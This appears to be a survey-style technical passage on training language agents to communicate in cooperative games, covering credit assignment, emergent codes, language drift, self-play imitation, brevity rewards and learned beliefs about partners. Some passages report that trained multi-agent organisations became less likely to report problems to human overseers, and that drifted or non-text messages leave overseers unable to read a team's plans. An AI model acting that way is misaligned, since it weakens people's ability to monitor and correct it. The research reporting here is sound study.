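In the simplest version, a single policy plays both sides. Let $\theta$ stand for its parameters and $\bar U$ for the average score of recent games. After each game, the training procedure moves the parameters a small step in the direction

$$(U - \bar U)\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid w,\, s_j,\, a_{1:t-1})$$

where $j$ is the player who acted at step $t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in the parameters that makes the action $a_t$ more likely. If a game scores above average, all of its actions become more likely, and if it scores below average, they all become less likely. Over many games, these steps raise the expected score.

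The example round of InfoJigsaw scored −50. If recent games had averaged −100, this rule would reinforce "square", "circle" and the final click equally. But "circle" helped the most, and opening with "bottom" instead of "square" would have scored 0. Deciding how much each action contributed to a shared result is the credit assignment problem.

Luck averages out over enough games, but it can take many. If a message raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%, it takes about 200 games with the message and 200 without it for the difference in win rates to reach twice its standard error. In a long conversation, variation in the other messages adds to the noise.

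One shortcut is to give later messages more credit. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains models by self-play in cooperative and competitive conversations. It passes the final reward backwards and shrinks it by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 0.9, a message four steps before the end gets $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of the last message's credit. This method would suit Chu and Shen's table games poorly, because the opening question in those games determines whether the reply is useful.

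Another option is to have a stronger model rate every move. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) does this for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. It uses ratings from OpenAI's o3 to train a 4-billion-parameter model. Each move then has its own reward, but the small model learns to make the moves o3 rates highly, which may not be the moves that win.

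### Getting a first signal understood

Agents that start without a language have a further problem, because a speaker cannot improve until the listener responds to what it says. David Lewis's lantern game shows why. Suppose the two routes are equally likely. The sender shows one lantern with probability $p$ if the British are coming by land and $q$ if they are coming by sea. The receiver prepares for a land attack with probability $x$ after seeing one lantern and $y$ after seeing two. Their chance of success is

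$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{(p-q)(x-y)}{2}$$

If the receiver ignores the lanterns, then $x = y$ and the chance is 1/2 whatever the sender does, so the sender has nothing to learn from. Likewise, if the sender ignores the route, then $p = q$ and the receiver has nothing to learn from. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that this outcome, known as babbling, can occur even when the players share a payoff. Such games have some equilibria in which the messages are fully informative and others in which they carry no information, and in both kinds neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

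In the lantern game, a little luck can be enough for the players to start forming a code. If $p-q$ and $x-y$ are both 0.1, the chance of success is only 50.5%, but each player can now do slightly better by increasing its own difference, which gives the other more reason to do the same. If both differences are −0.1, the players drift towards the opposite code, which works equally well. To check whether a code has emerged, researchers need to measure both whether messages depend on the sender's private state and whether actions depend on the messages.

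*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster et al., 2016) was an early demonstration with neural networks. Its agents played prisoners in a well-known riddle. Each day, a warden takes one prisoner to a room with a switch, which is the prisoners' only means of communication. The prisoner can turn it on or off, or announce that everyone has now visited the room. With only three prisoners and four days, the paper's formula gives more than $10^{216}$ joint policies.

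The study compared two ways for agents to learn to communicate through a switch. In the first, setting the switch was an action like any other, and agents learned from the score. In the second, the switch could take any value during training, so the training procedure could trace the listener's error back through the message and work out how the speaker should have changed it. During play, the switch went back to being on or off. The second method learned faster. Agents also did better when they all used the same network. With separate networks, agents that learned only from the score could not beat agents that could not communicate in one of the tests. A language model's words are not continuous values that can be adjusted slightly, so most training of language agents resembles the first method.

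Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, used a game in which each of two agents has information the other needs. Each has one of three private states, which it sees only at the start. At each of ten steps, it must choose one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's. The correct actions also vary with the step and with a number that only the acting agent sees, so repeating a fixed action doesn't work. An agent can send one of six tokens, which have no meaning at first, or stay silent. Both agents earn the same task reward, but each receives a small penalty whenever it sends a token.

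After training, the agents acted correctly on their partner's state 91.1% of the time, compared with 33.3%, the chance level, when Wu and Xiao blocked the messages. Both agents got both actions right in 85.7% of steps with messages and 10.6% without. All ten training runs produced a working code, but no two produced the same one, so tokens from a separately trained agent did not help on average.

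Wu and Xiao introduced the penalty for speaking only in the last of four training phases. Early on, messages mean nothing to the listener, so an agent penalized for sending them from the start would probably learn to keep quiet. By the end of training, the agents spoke more when speaking was worth more. Each could see a sometimes garbled copy of its own last message. A garbled copy after step 1 made the agent 36 percentage points more likely to speak next. After step 3, when its partner usually knew its state already, the increase was only 3 points.

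### Drift away from human language

A language model starts out with human language, but training on the shared score alone doesn't reward keeping it, because any code that both copies can decode earns the same score. Two 2017 papers made this problem well known. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues studied agents that invented languages people could not readily interpret. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Mike Lewis, Yarats and colleagues started with models trained on human negotiations, but during self-play the models' messages could still drift away from language that people understand.

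Mike Lewis and colleagues dealt with this by alternating between self-play and further training on the human negotiations. A common alternative is to subtract a penalty from the score:

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a model trained on human text, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from that model's. A larger $\beta$ keeps the messages closer to ordinary language. Researchers can also teach agents a small human-designed vocabulary. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with a team trained to hunt prey. When given typed directions such as "north", the agents tended to head that way.

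Such measures may limit how well a model can do. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study reinforcement learning that rewards a language model only for a correct final answer. They define drift as a model's average divergence from human language. They prove that this training sets no upper limit on drift, whereas learning from fixed examples does, and that for any cap on drift, a looser cap allows a higher expected reward. They conclude that developers cannot keep a model's reasoning readable without giving up some performance.

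The last proof is weaker support for that conclusion than it seems, because its definition of drift covers answers as well as language. Suppose people answer a question correctly 99% of the time. A model that writes ordinary English but almost never gives the wrong answer counts as having drifted, and its drift grows without limit as its chance of error approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, though they argue that this still changes what the reasoning means. They have not yet tested the result experimentally, but they cite one practical case, in which DeepSeek penalised its R1-Zero model for mixing languages and got more readable reasoning but lower scores.

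Sullivan and Koller's experiments test the simpler claim that rewarding only the answer makes drift more likely. They trained each of three small models on school mathematics problems ten times, five by reinforcement learning and five on written solutions. Other models then tried to guess the final answer from part of the reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned from the score was harder to follow than reasoning learned from written solutions. The training method made almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems. Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift occurs when a model has to discover new ways of solving a task. Llama and Gemma models from different runs also had more trouble following each other's reasoning if they had learned from the score, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction.

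These results are about reasoning that no partner had to read. In a game, messages do have to make sense to the listener, but in self-play the listener is a copy that changes along with the speaker, so this requirement does little to keep the messages readable to anyone else. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes readability to bystanders as one of the benefits of a shared language. Some multi-agent systems already lack this benefit because their agents exchange internal numerical states instead of text. This lets them send more information, but a person checking why the team made a mistake, or whether it is planning something harmful, has no messages to read.

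### Filtered behaviour cloning

Drift was one reason to doubt that self-play would work for cooperative language games. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tested it on a version of the negotiation game from *Deal or No Deal?* Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only how many points each type of item is worth to itself. They talk, and then each privately submits a list of the items it will take. If the two lists don't add up to exactly the items available, both players score zero. In the cooperative version, each player's reward is the sum of both players' points, so they should give each item to whoever values it more.

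Liao and colleagues used filtered behaviour cloning, in which a model imitates its own better games. The procedure is short:

1. Take a language model $M$, and choose the number of games per round, $K$, and the maximum number of rounds, $N$. Liao and colleagues mostly used 500 games and 10 rounds.
2. Start each round with an empty set of dialogues and an empty list of rewards.
3. Have $M$ play $K$ games with itself. Save every game as two dialogues, one from each player's point of view, along with that player's reward.
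4. Work out the average of all $2K$ rewards, $\bar R = \frac{1}{2K}\sum r$.
5. Keep a dialogue only if its reward is higher than $\bar R$.
6. Fine-tune $M$ on the dialogues that remain.
7. Begin the next round with the new $M$, unless a rule for stopping early has been met.

The procedure does not separate good messages from bad ones, so a pointless remark in a successful game stays in the training data and a good question in a failed game drops out. In the cooperative version, both players get the same reward, so the two dialogues from a game are always kept or dropped together.

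The model was GPT-3.5, which at first reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games, or about 34 in 500. The average score was 0.7, so almost any agreement scored above average, even with a poor split. The first round therefore mainly taught the model how to finish a game. The filter can select for better splits only in later rounds, once the average has risen. Two open-weight models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, scored above zero too rarely for the first round to improve them.

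| Cooperative game | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With a person, before | With a person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Valid agreement | 6.8% | 91.0% | 32.7% | 64.0% |
| Efficient split | 5.8% | 89.6% | 16.3% | 38.0% |

A split is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if neither player could get more points without the other getting fewer. The best possible average score in self-play is 15. Scores with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round. The percentages in the "after" columns come from the end of training, so they don't describe the same games as the peak.

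Most of the improvement came from reaching agreement in more games. In self-play, the average score divided by the agreement rate rose from about 10 points per agreement before training to 13 after. If only the agreement rate had changed, the average score would have risen to about 9.4, roughly three quarters of the total gain. The model broke a rule of the interface, for example by sending a message and a proposal together, in 56% of cooperative games before training and less than 1% after. The share of messages that misstated a point value, proposed an impossible split or contradicted an earlier agreement fell from 24% to 4%. GPT-4 classified these messages, and its labels matched the researchers' on 92% of a sample.

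Liao and colleagues found no clear gain in strategy. Their most direct evidence comes from the original version of the game, in which each player scores only its own points. Scores with people rose over the rounds of training (correlation 0.29), but the correlation disappeared (−0.04) when they excluded games without an agreement. In the cooperative version, the trained model still failed to reach an efficient split in 62% of its games with people.

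Other evidence also suggests that the model mainly had to learn what the game required. GPT-4 scored 8.8 with a copy of itself without any training. When Liao and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a few hundred successful games generated by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 scored 11.3 with a copy of itself and 11.0 with people before any self-play training. Self-play then raised its score with people to at most 11.7.

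The messages did not drift into a private code. Cooperative conversations became longer, their vocabulary did not shrink, and the models often told each other exactly what each item was worth to them. People could still play with the trained model, although some didn't read its longest messages in full. Ten rounds may have been too few for drift to occur. Liao and colleagues also suggest that a model trained on text from many people may be less likely to adapt too closely to itself.

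Newer methods still learn from success but break the games into smaller pieces. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) turns each successful transcript into separate examples that pair the state of the game with the next message. In *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, Li (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a collection of dialogue games and found that many of its failures were repeated guesses, badly formatted moves and moves that ignored feedback it had just received. Correcting these errors turn by turn, after training on a broad set of games, raised its score on the public games from 10.67 to 38.92. Like GPT-3.5, though, the model had mostly learned the rules of particular games. It scored only 7.88 on unfamiliar games, and its largest gains there were on variants of the games Li had targeted.

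### Rewarding success and charging for length

The models in the cooperative negotiation had no incentive to be brief. People who repeatedly describe the same things to each other tend to settle on short names for them, which are conventions in Lewis's sense. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this by combining success with a preference for fewer words. In each round of their game, a speaker describes one of four pictures and a listener guesses which one it is. The game continues until each picture has been the target five times.

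On each turn, the speaker model writes four descriptions, and a listener model uses each one to guess the target picture. The shortest description that leads to a correct guess becomes the preferred example. If the target is a man with a red kite and another picture shows a different man, "a man" fits both, so the listener may guess wrong.

| Description | Words | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|
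| "A man flying a red kite on a beach" | 9 | Right |
| "The man with the red kite" | 6 | Right |
| "Red kite" | 2 | Right |
| "Man" | 1 | Wrong |

"Red kite" is preferred to the other three, so preference training makes it more likely relative to each of them. Training on success alone would make "man" less likely but would not favor "red kite" over the nine-word description, and training on length alone would teach the model to say "man".

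Vaduguru and colleagues never compare a description with earlier ones of the same picture. The descriptions still get shorter over a game, because the listener can see the previous rounds. A phrase too vague for the first round may be clear in the fourth, when both players remember what it referred to.

The trained speaker, based on Google's Gemma 3 12B, was tested with human listeners. Over the course of a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, which have no obvious names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. In one tangram game, the speaker first mentioned a "triangle tail" and later left it out without confusing the listener. People also responded faster to this speaker than to models that didn't shorten their descriptions.

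The ablation results were consistent with the kite example. A speaker trained on success alone was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7% during the game. Vaduguru and colleagues tested a speaker trained on length alone with GPT-5 mini as the listener, and accuracy dropped almost to chance.

Two features make learning easier here than in most games where both sides have private states. Every message gets an immediate result, and training compares it with alternatives for the same turn, so credit assignment is hardly a problem. The listener model also stays fixed while the speaker learns. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a study of bargaining, also uses a fixed partner, so that the reward for a given strategy doesn't shift during training and two learners don't adapt to each other in unhelpful ways. Vaduguru and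 colleagues warn that brevity can conflict with honesty in other settings, since a model that recommends a product in few words might leave out something the buyer needs to know.

### Shared scores for teams of language models

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, compared training on the team's final result alone with CoSIR, a method that gives each message its own reward. In the training task, two to four copies of a model have to choose the best of four options. Each option has ratings on five attributes, and each agent sees only some of the ratings. CoSIR rewards agents for sharing or requesting ratings that should make their teammates' beliefs more accurate, and for using what they have learned. Chen and colleagues then tested the models on seven other collaborative tasks.

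| Average score on seven new tasks | Before training | Team result only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

Training on the team's result raised the average by less than two points for every model, and by less than half a point for the two smaller ones. This fits the view that a single result is a weak signal, but the comparison with CoSIR doesn't isolate the effect of crediting messages, because CoSIR also rewarded agents for adding up the ratings correctly and for choosing well in private. The scores also come from new tasks, so they don't show how much each model improved at the game it trained on.

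A much larger project, *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), suggests that one shared score can be enough if there are plenty of games to learn from. It trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as an organisation, in which one copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, which exchange messages and share files. All the copies have the same parameters, and every token they write gets the same credit, based on the organisation's total reward. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2.5, had trained only the agent in charge, because when all the agents were trained, it was unclear which deserved the credit and training was unstable.

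Zarov and colleagues usually ran 16 attempts at each task and compared each attempt with the others in its group. Every training step used at least 200 such groups, so some of the differences due to luck could cancel out. Over 200 steps, the average score on 16 new benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, including runs in which the model worked alone. After training, an organisation with up to eight hires beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. But a single agent that could write as many tokens as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of the gain. The organisation's main advantage was speed, as it reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

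These organisations are only loosely comparable to players in a sequential language game. Agents can read everything their colleagues have written, including their reasoning, so what one agent knows is private only until another looks it up. The reward also depended on more than the task result. Zarov and colleagues penalised organisations that hired fewer agents than allowed, so the model had a reason to use teammates even when it didn't need them.

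The agents' reasoning became more clipped during training and used "a", "an" and "the" less often, although the trend was uneven. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the model was saving time because each task had a time limit. They also tested what the agents told people outside the organisation. The agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, but in two of three scenarios they became less likely to report a problem to their human overseers. Zarov and colleagues think this may be because training never rewarded such reports, but they did not test that explanation.

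## Training an explicit belief about the partner

A low shared score doesn't show whether an agent misjudged its partner's private state or judged it correctly and then chose a poor action. Some researchers therefore split the agent into a part that forms a belief about the partner's private state and a part that uses this belief to choose an action. PIP and CRSA have the same division but update beliefs with hand-written rules, whereas agents in the methods below learn how to update them.

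### Learning from the partner's real cards

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, introduced Policy Belief Learning (PBL), which they first posted in 2018. Their players have no separate channel for messages, so they can inform each other only through their moves. Training has five steps:

1. Train a starting policy that ignores the partner.
2. Run many games of self-play, and record what each player observed together with the partner's true private state.
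3. Train a belief network to predict that private state from the partner's moves.
4. Hold the belief network fixed and improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with the belief as one of its inputs.
5. Go back to step 2, because the new policy's moves no longer mean quite what the old ones did.

The true private states serve as labels during training. When the agents play, each sees only its own.

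PBL also rewards a player for moves that help its partner guess correctly. Let $s$ be the player's private state and $b_t(s)$ the probability that the partner's belief gives it at step $t$. The extra reward for the next move is

$$r_{\text{comm}} = \log b_{t+1}(s) - \max_{u \le t}\, \log b_u(s)$$

If a move raises the partner's belief in the true state from 1/4 to 1/2, the reward is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The change is measured from the partner's best belief so far, so a player can't gain reward by misleading its partner and then correcting the mistake. The policy learns from the game's reward plus $\alpha$ times this belief reward.

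This helps in Lewis's lantern game, where a sender learns nothing as long as the receiver ignores the lanterns. A belief network can detect even an accidental link between lanterns and route. The sender then gets a higher reward for strengthening the link, even before the receiver's actions change. But the sender is rewarded for information whether or not the partner needs it. Tian and colleagues started with $\alpha = 5$ and gradually lowered it.

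Tian and colleagues mainly tested their method on bidding in bridge. Two partners, who each see only their own 13 cards, take turns bidding to settle how many tricks they will try to win and which suit, if any, will be trumps. A bid gives the partner information about the bidder's hand, but it is also a commitment, because the last bid becomes the contract and bids can only go up. Tian and colleagues removed the competition by having the opposing pair always pass, and tested the players on 30,000 new deals.

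A player trained to ignore its partner improved faster at first, but PBL overtook it after about 400 updates. PBL also finished ahead of a version without the communication reward and a version that trained the belief network only once. The order of the bids also mattered. Players who could recall only the latest bid averaged 0.065 out of a maximum of 1, which was better than the starting policy's 0.038 but worse than the score of players with the full history.

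On average, the partners' beliefs closely matched the bidders' hands. Bridge players often value a hand by counting four points for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack. Players who opened with one spade held an average of 4.5 points in spades, and their partners' beliefs implied 4.6. The match was looser for openings of four clubs, where bidders held an average of 5.3 points in diamonds and their partners expected 4.0. These figures show that the pair had a shared code, but they don't measure how precisely a bid identified a hand, because averages can agree even when many individual guesses are wrong.

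In bridge, both players used the same belief network, so a player could check exactly what its partner would conclude. Tian and colleagues also tried separate networks in a game where a silent guide knows which of three landmarks the listener should go to. The guide used its own network in place of the listener's. With the communication reward, the guide learned to approach the right landmark, and the listener followed. Without the reward, the listener ignored the guide and went to a point between all three landmarks. The two networks had learned the same prediction task from different data, so they may still have been quite similar.

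### Reading more than the literal message

Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents*, taught agents pragmatic inference in a reference game where a teacher speaks and a student listens. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others know, believe or want. The teacher keeps an estimate of the student's belief and predicts how each possible message would change it. The researchers trained the teacher and student alternately, keeping one fixed while they trained the other.

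One of their games has four sets of numbers as candidates, and the teacher may name a single number.

| Candidate | Number that no other candidate contains | Number that identifies it once the student knows the teacher's habits |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 9} | 9 | 9 |
| {3, 4, 5} | 5 | 5 |
| {1, 2, 4} | None | 1 or 4 |
| {2, 3} | None | 3 |

A literal student who hears "4" has to choose between {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4}. After training, the student has learned that the teacher says "5" for {3, 4, 5}, so "4" must mean {1, 2, 4}. Each round of training can add another such step. The agents reach a greater reasoning depth without representing "I think that you think that I think", which would take far more computation.

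The student found the target in 98.9% of games with four sets and 93.2% with seven. An earlier method in which only the speaker considered the other candidates reached 96.8% and 80.8%. The difference was largest on the hardest tenth of the seven-set games, where the success rates were 88.3% and 66.2%. Targets that needed another step of elimination remained difficult. They appeared in only about 3% of the number games, so training gave the agents little incentive to learn that step.

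The agents also kept to the meanings they started with. Yuan and colleagues first taught some of the agents what each word literally means, then let them adapt to each other. When the target was a new object among four candidates, 98.8% of the teacher's messages named a property the object had, compared with 74.5% for the earlier method. Training one player at a time probably helps, because a teacher who abandons the agreed meanings confuses a student who has not yet changed. However, the student in this game has no private state, and during training it has to report its belief to the teacher after every message.

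### Guessing without an answer key

PBL needs the partner's true private state during training, which is easy to obtain in a simulated card game but often impossible elsewhere. *EpiAgent* (2026) does without it by testing each guess on what the partner does next. A single language model does both jobs. It first writes down a guess $\hat s$ about the other player's private state and then chooses an action with that guess in its input. The overall policy is an average over the guesses it might have made:

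$$\pi_j(a \mid s_j, h) = \sum_{\hat s} b(\hat s \mid s_j, h)\; \mu(a \mid s_j, h, \hat s)$$

Here $b$ is the belief stage, $\mu$ is the planning stage, $s_j$ is the player's own private state and $h$ is the history.

Choosing an action for each guess and then averaging those actions is different from choosing the best action for an uncertain belief. Suppose the letter player in InfoJigsaw thinks the square and the bottom circle are equally likely to be the goal, and one more message would raise her chance of a correct click from 50% to 100%. Under Khani and colleagues' payoffs, she should send the message. But a planner that treats each guess as certain will click on the square half the time and on the bottom circle the other half. It never sends the message, because a player who is already certain of the goal has no use for it. EpiAgent reduces this problem by writing a confidence rating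 next to each guess, and it also gives its planner the history.

The two stages depend on each other. The planner needs good guesses, and the belief stage has to learn from the games that the planner produces. *EpiAgent* writes this as a two-level optimisation:

$$\max_{\mu}\; J_{\text{plan}}\big(\mu,\, b^*(\mu)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad b^*(\mu) \in \arg\max_{b}\; J_{\text{belief}}(b, \mu)$$

The inner problem is to find the belief stage that suits the games a given planner $\mu$ plays. The outer problem is to find the planner that does best with its matching belief stage. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the belief stage for every planner, so the method approximates it by alternating between the two objectives every ten updates. The planner's objective is the game score plus a bonus for varied actions, which keeps the planner from settling too early on moves based on poor guesses.

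The belief stage earns a reward for predicting the next observation $o_{t+1}$, which is usually the other player's reply:

$$r_{\text{pred}}(\hat s) = \log p(o_{t+1} \mid h, a, s_j, \hat s)$$

A guess gets a high reward if it makes the partner's actual reply likely. The model itself computes the probability of the reply, adjusted for length. In self-play the same model also writes the replies, so it can predict reasonably well how a player with a given private state would behave.

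### What prediction cannot tell apart

A partner's reply is useful for training only if it depends on his private state. Suppose the letter player's candidates are the top and bottom circles, and her partner sees a 2 on exactly one of them. He says "circle" with probability 0.8 whichever one has the 2, so that reply is not useful for training.

| Partner's private state | Chance that he says "circle" | Reward for guessing this state when he does | Right click |
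|---|---|---|---|
| 2 on the top circle | 0.8 | $\log 0.8 \approx -0.22$ | Top |
| 2 on the bottom circle | 0.8 | $\log 0.8 \approx -0.22$ | Bottom |

Both guesses earn the same reward, although they call for different clicks. More games will not help if the rest of the partner's behaviour is also the same in both states. Labels would help if one state were more common. If the bottom circle had the 2 in 90% of the training games, PBL's belief network would learn to give that state a probability of 90%. A model trained on prediction could always guess "top" without losing any reward, despite being wrong in 90% of games.

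In a cooperative game, the partner could solve the problem by saying "top" or "bottom". PBL's communication reward would encourage this, since those words would improve the letter player's belief. EpiAgent has no such reward, so its speaker would have to discover the better words from the game score.

The prediction reward also encourages overconfidence. Suppose the evidence so far gives state X a probability of 70% and state Y 30%. A partner in state X answers "yes" nine times in ten, and a partner in state Y does so once in ten. A model maximises its average reward, at about −0.85, by always guessing X, the likelier state. Guessing X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time reduces the average to about −1.06. A belief network trained with labels instead minimises its error by reporting a 70% probability for X.

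### How much the learned beliefs helped

*EpiAgent* tested the method with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, in two games. In one, a buyer and a seller bargained over an item's price, and in the other, two players played five rounds of Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. The program secretly gave each player a persona, such as a patient negotiator or a frequent bluffer. The table shows average rewards against the same five types of opponent.

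| Training | Bargaining, as seller | Kuhn poker, as first player |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no belief stage | 0.248 | 0.040 |
| Belief stage added, but only planning trained | 0.204 | 0.031 |
| Both stages trained | 0.321 | 0.091 |

Adding an untrained belief stage, in which the agent wrote down a guess before acting, made the agent do slightly worse. It improved only when training covered both stages. The poker result also depended on how often training switched between the two stages. Against an untrained opponent, the agent scored 0.181 with a switch every ten updates, but only about 0.04 with a switch every five or fifteen.

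The guesses about personas became more accurate during training in both games. To test whether the planner used them, the researchers replaced the agent's guess with a random persona or with the true one.

| Persona given to the planner | Buyer | Seller | Poker, second player | Poker, first player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The agent's own guess | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
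| True | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.232 | 0.195 |

In three of the four roles, the agent's own guesses gave it 72–80% of the benefit of knowing the true persona. Sellers got only 23%, a gain of 0.023, which is smaller than the standard deviation of their score. These results are fairly good evidence that the planner responds to the guess, because the same trained model played in all three conditions.

Neither game is fully cooperative. In bargaining, both sides benefit from a deal but disagree about the price, and in poker one player's gain is the other's loss. Nobody has tested EpiAgent in a game with a common payoff. The agent's beliefs are also about a persona, a style of play that affects many moves, whereas the private state in InfoJigsaw is a set of facts, and a player may hear only one or two messages about them. In poker, the agent doesn't record a guess about the opponent's card. On the other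 hand, a partner who wants to be understood should be easier to read than a bluffer.

### Anticipating how the partner will learn

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* takes the partner into account during training without giving the agent a separate belief. Its cooperative game is a reference game based on RSA, in which the speaker names one feature of the target per turn until the listener identifies the target. The reward is highest when the two players need no more turns than an ideal pair would.

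In one game, the target is a dry, blue, smooth circle and the speaker says "circle", which fits three of the eight objects. One of the three is rough, and a good speaker would have described it as "rough", so the listener can rule it out, leaving two. The model first imitates 15,000 conversations whose moves come from this kind of calculation, and then improves through reinforcement learning.

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the partner's policy as fixed during each update. Foresight optimisation adds a term for how the partner will respond when it learns in turn. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two players' parameters and $U_1$ and $U_2$ their expected rewards, player 1 moves its parameters in the direction

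$$\nabla_{\theta_1} U_1 + \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2} U_1\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} U_2$$

The added term has two factors. One measures how much player 1 would gain from a change in player 2's policy, and the other measures how player 1 can influence the direction in which player 2 learns. The weight $\eta$ scales the term.

The lantern game shows what the term can do. If $d$ is how strongly the lanterns depend on the route and $c$ how strongly the receiver's actions depend on the lanterns, the chance of success is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{dc}{2}$. Ordinary learning changes $d$ in proportion to $c/2$. With foresight, the change is proportional to

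$$\frac{c}{2} + \eta\,\frac{d}{4}$$

A sender with a slight habit of showing one lantern for land now has a reason to strengthen that habit even when $c = 0$, because a clearer signal gives the receiver something to learn. PBL's communication reward has a similar effect but requires access to the sender's true private state. Foresight optimisation needs only the game's reward, though with language models it relies on a rough approximation, and both players share the same parameters.

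Conversations in the RSA game earned higher rewards when one player was a model trained with foresight, and the gain was slightly larger when that model was the listener. The researchers also tested models trained on the RSA game on seven other games. Llama 3 8B averaged 59.3 with foresight and 56.2 with ordinary reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-14B averaged 62.0 and 60.7 respectively. Players in those games mostly try to maximise their own score, so the results provide little evidence about cooperative communication.

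Another training method, GRPO, failed on the RSA game because the model's output probabilities collapsed. GRPO compares each attempt with the average of a group, and the researchers suspect that this penalised conversations that succeeded but took slightly too long, which taught the model to avoid moves that worked.

### Knowing what the partner will do and acting on it

A better belief stage is useful only if the agent acts on its beliefs. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (*Position*, 2024) use "literal theory of mind" for the ability to predict others and "functional theory of mind" for the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They tested both with 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. Each win added 1 point and each loss subtracted 1.

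| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round | Points lost if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |

Losses are measured relative to perfect play, and random play loses 1 point per round. Llama 2 70B could almost always predict its opponent's next move but played barely better than chance. For Mixtral, 0.050 of the loss comes from wrong predictions and the other 0.492 from failing to act on correct ones.

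These models date from 2023, and Riemer and colleagues asked for predictions and moves in separate prompts, so a model choosing its move had not necessarily made a prediction first. EpiAgent addresses this by giving its planner the guess about the partner. It has since become common to distinguish making a prediction from using it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the problem the knowing-doing gap, and *DialToM* (2026) tests separately whether a model can infer someone's state of mind from a conversation and whether it can use that to forecast what happens next.

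Both kinds of failure appear in Decrypto, a word game that Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) adapted for language models in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords. On each turn, Alice gives three hints that should lead Bob to a code without letting an eavesdropper, Eve, work it out. The researchers asked each model playing Alice to predict Eve's guess from the hints it had just given. Every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that Eve would crack the code on nearly every turn, but she did so only about 52% of the time. These models predicted that Eve would succeed even on the first turn, when she can only pick one of 24 codes at random.

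Lupu and colleagues describe this as a double failure. The models reasoned as if Eve knew the keywords, and if they expected her to succeed, they should have given different hints. Telling them that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference.

Training on questions about beliefs did not make a model better at this game either. One version of Llama 3.1 8B was further trained on stories that test whether a reader can track each character's beliefs. Playing Bob with hints written by people, it lasted an average of 2.5 turns per game, compared with 3.0 for the original model, and neither won any games. Human partners won 40% of the same ten games. The strongest of the models tested, all of which are now old, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which won 17%. The comparison favours people because the human Alices had chosen their hints for a human Bob.

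*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for beliefs inside three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's card or strategy, from a model's internal activity. In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked directly. Some of that advantage may be because the probes were trained on the true answers and the models were not.

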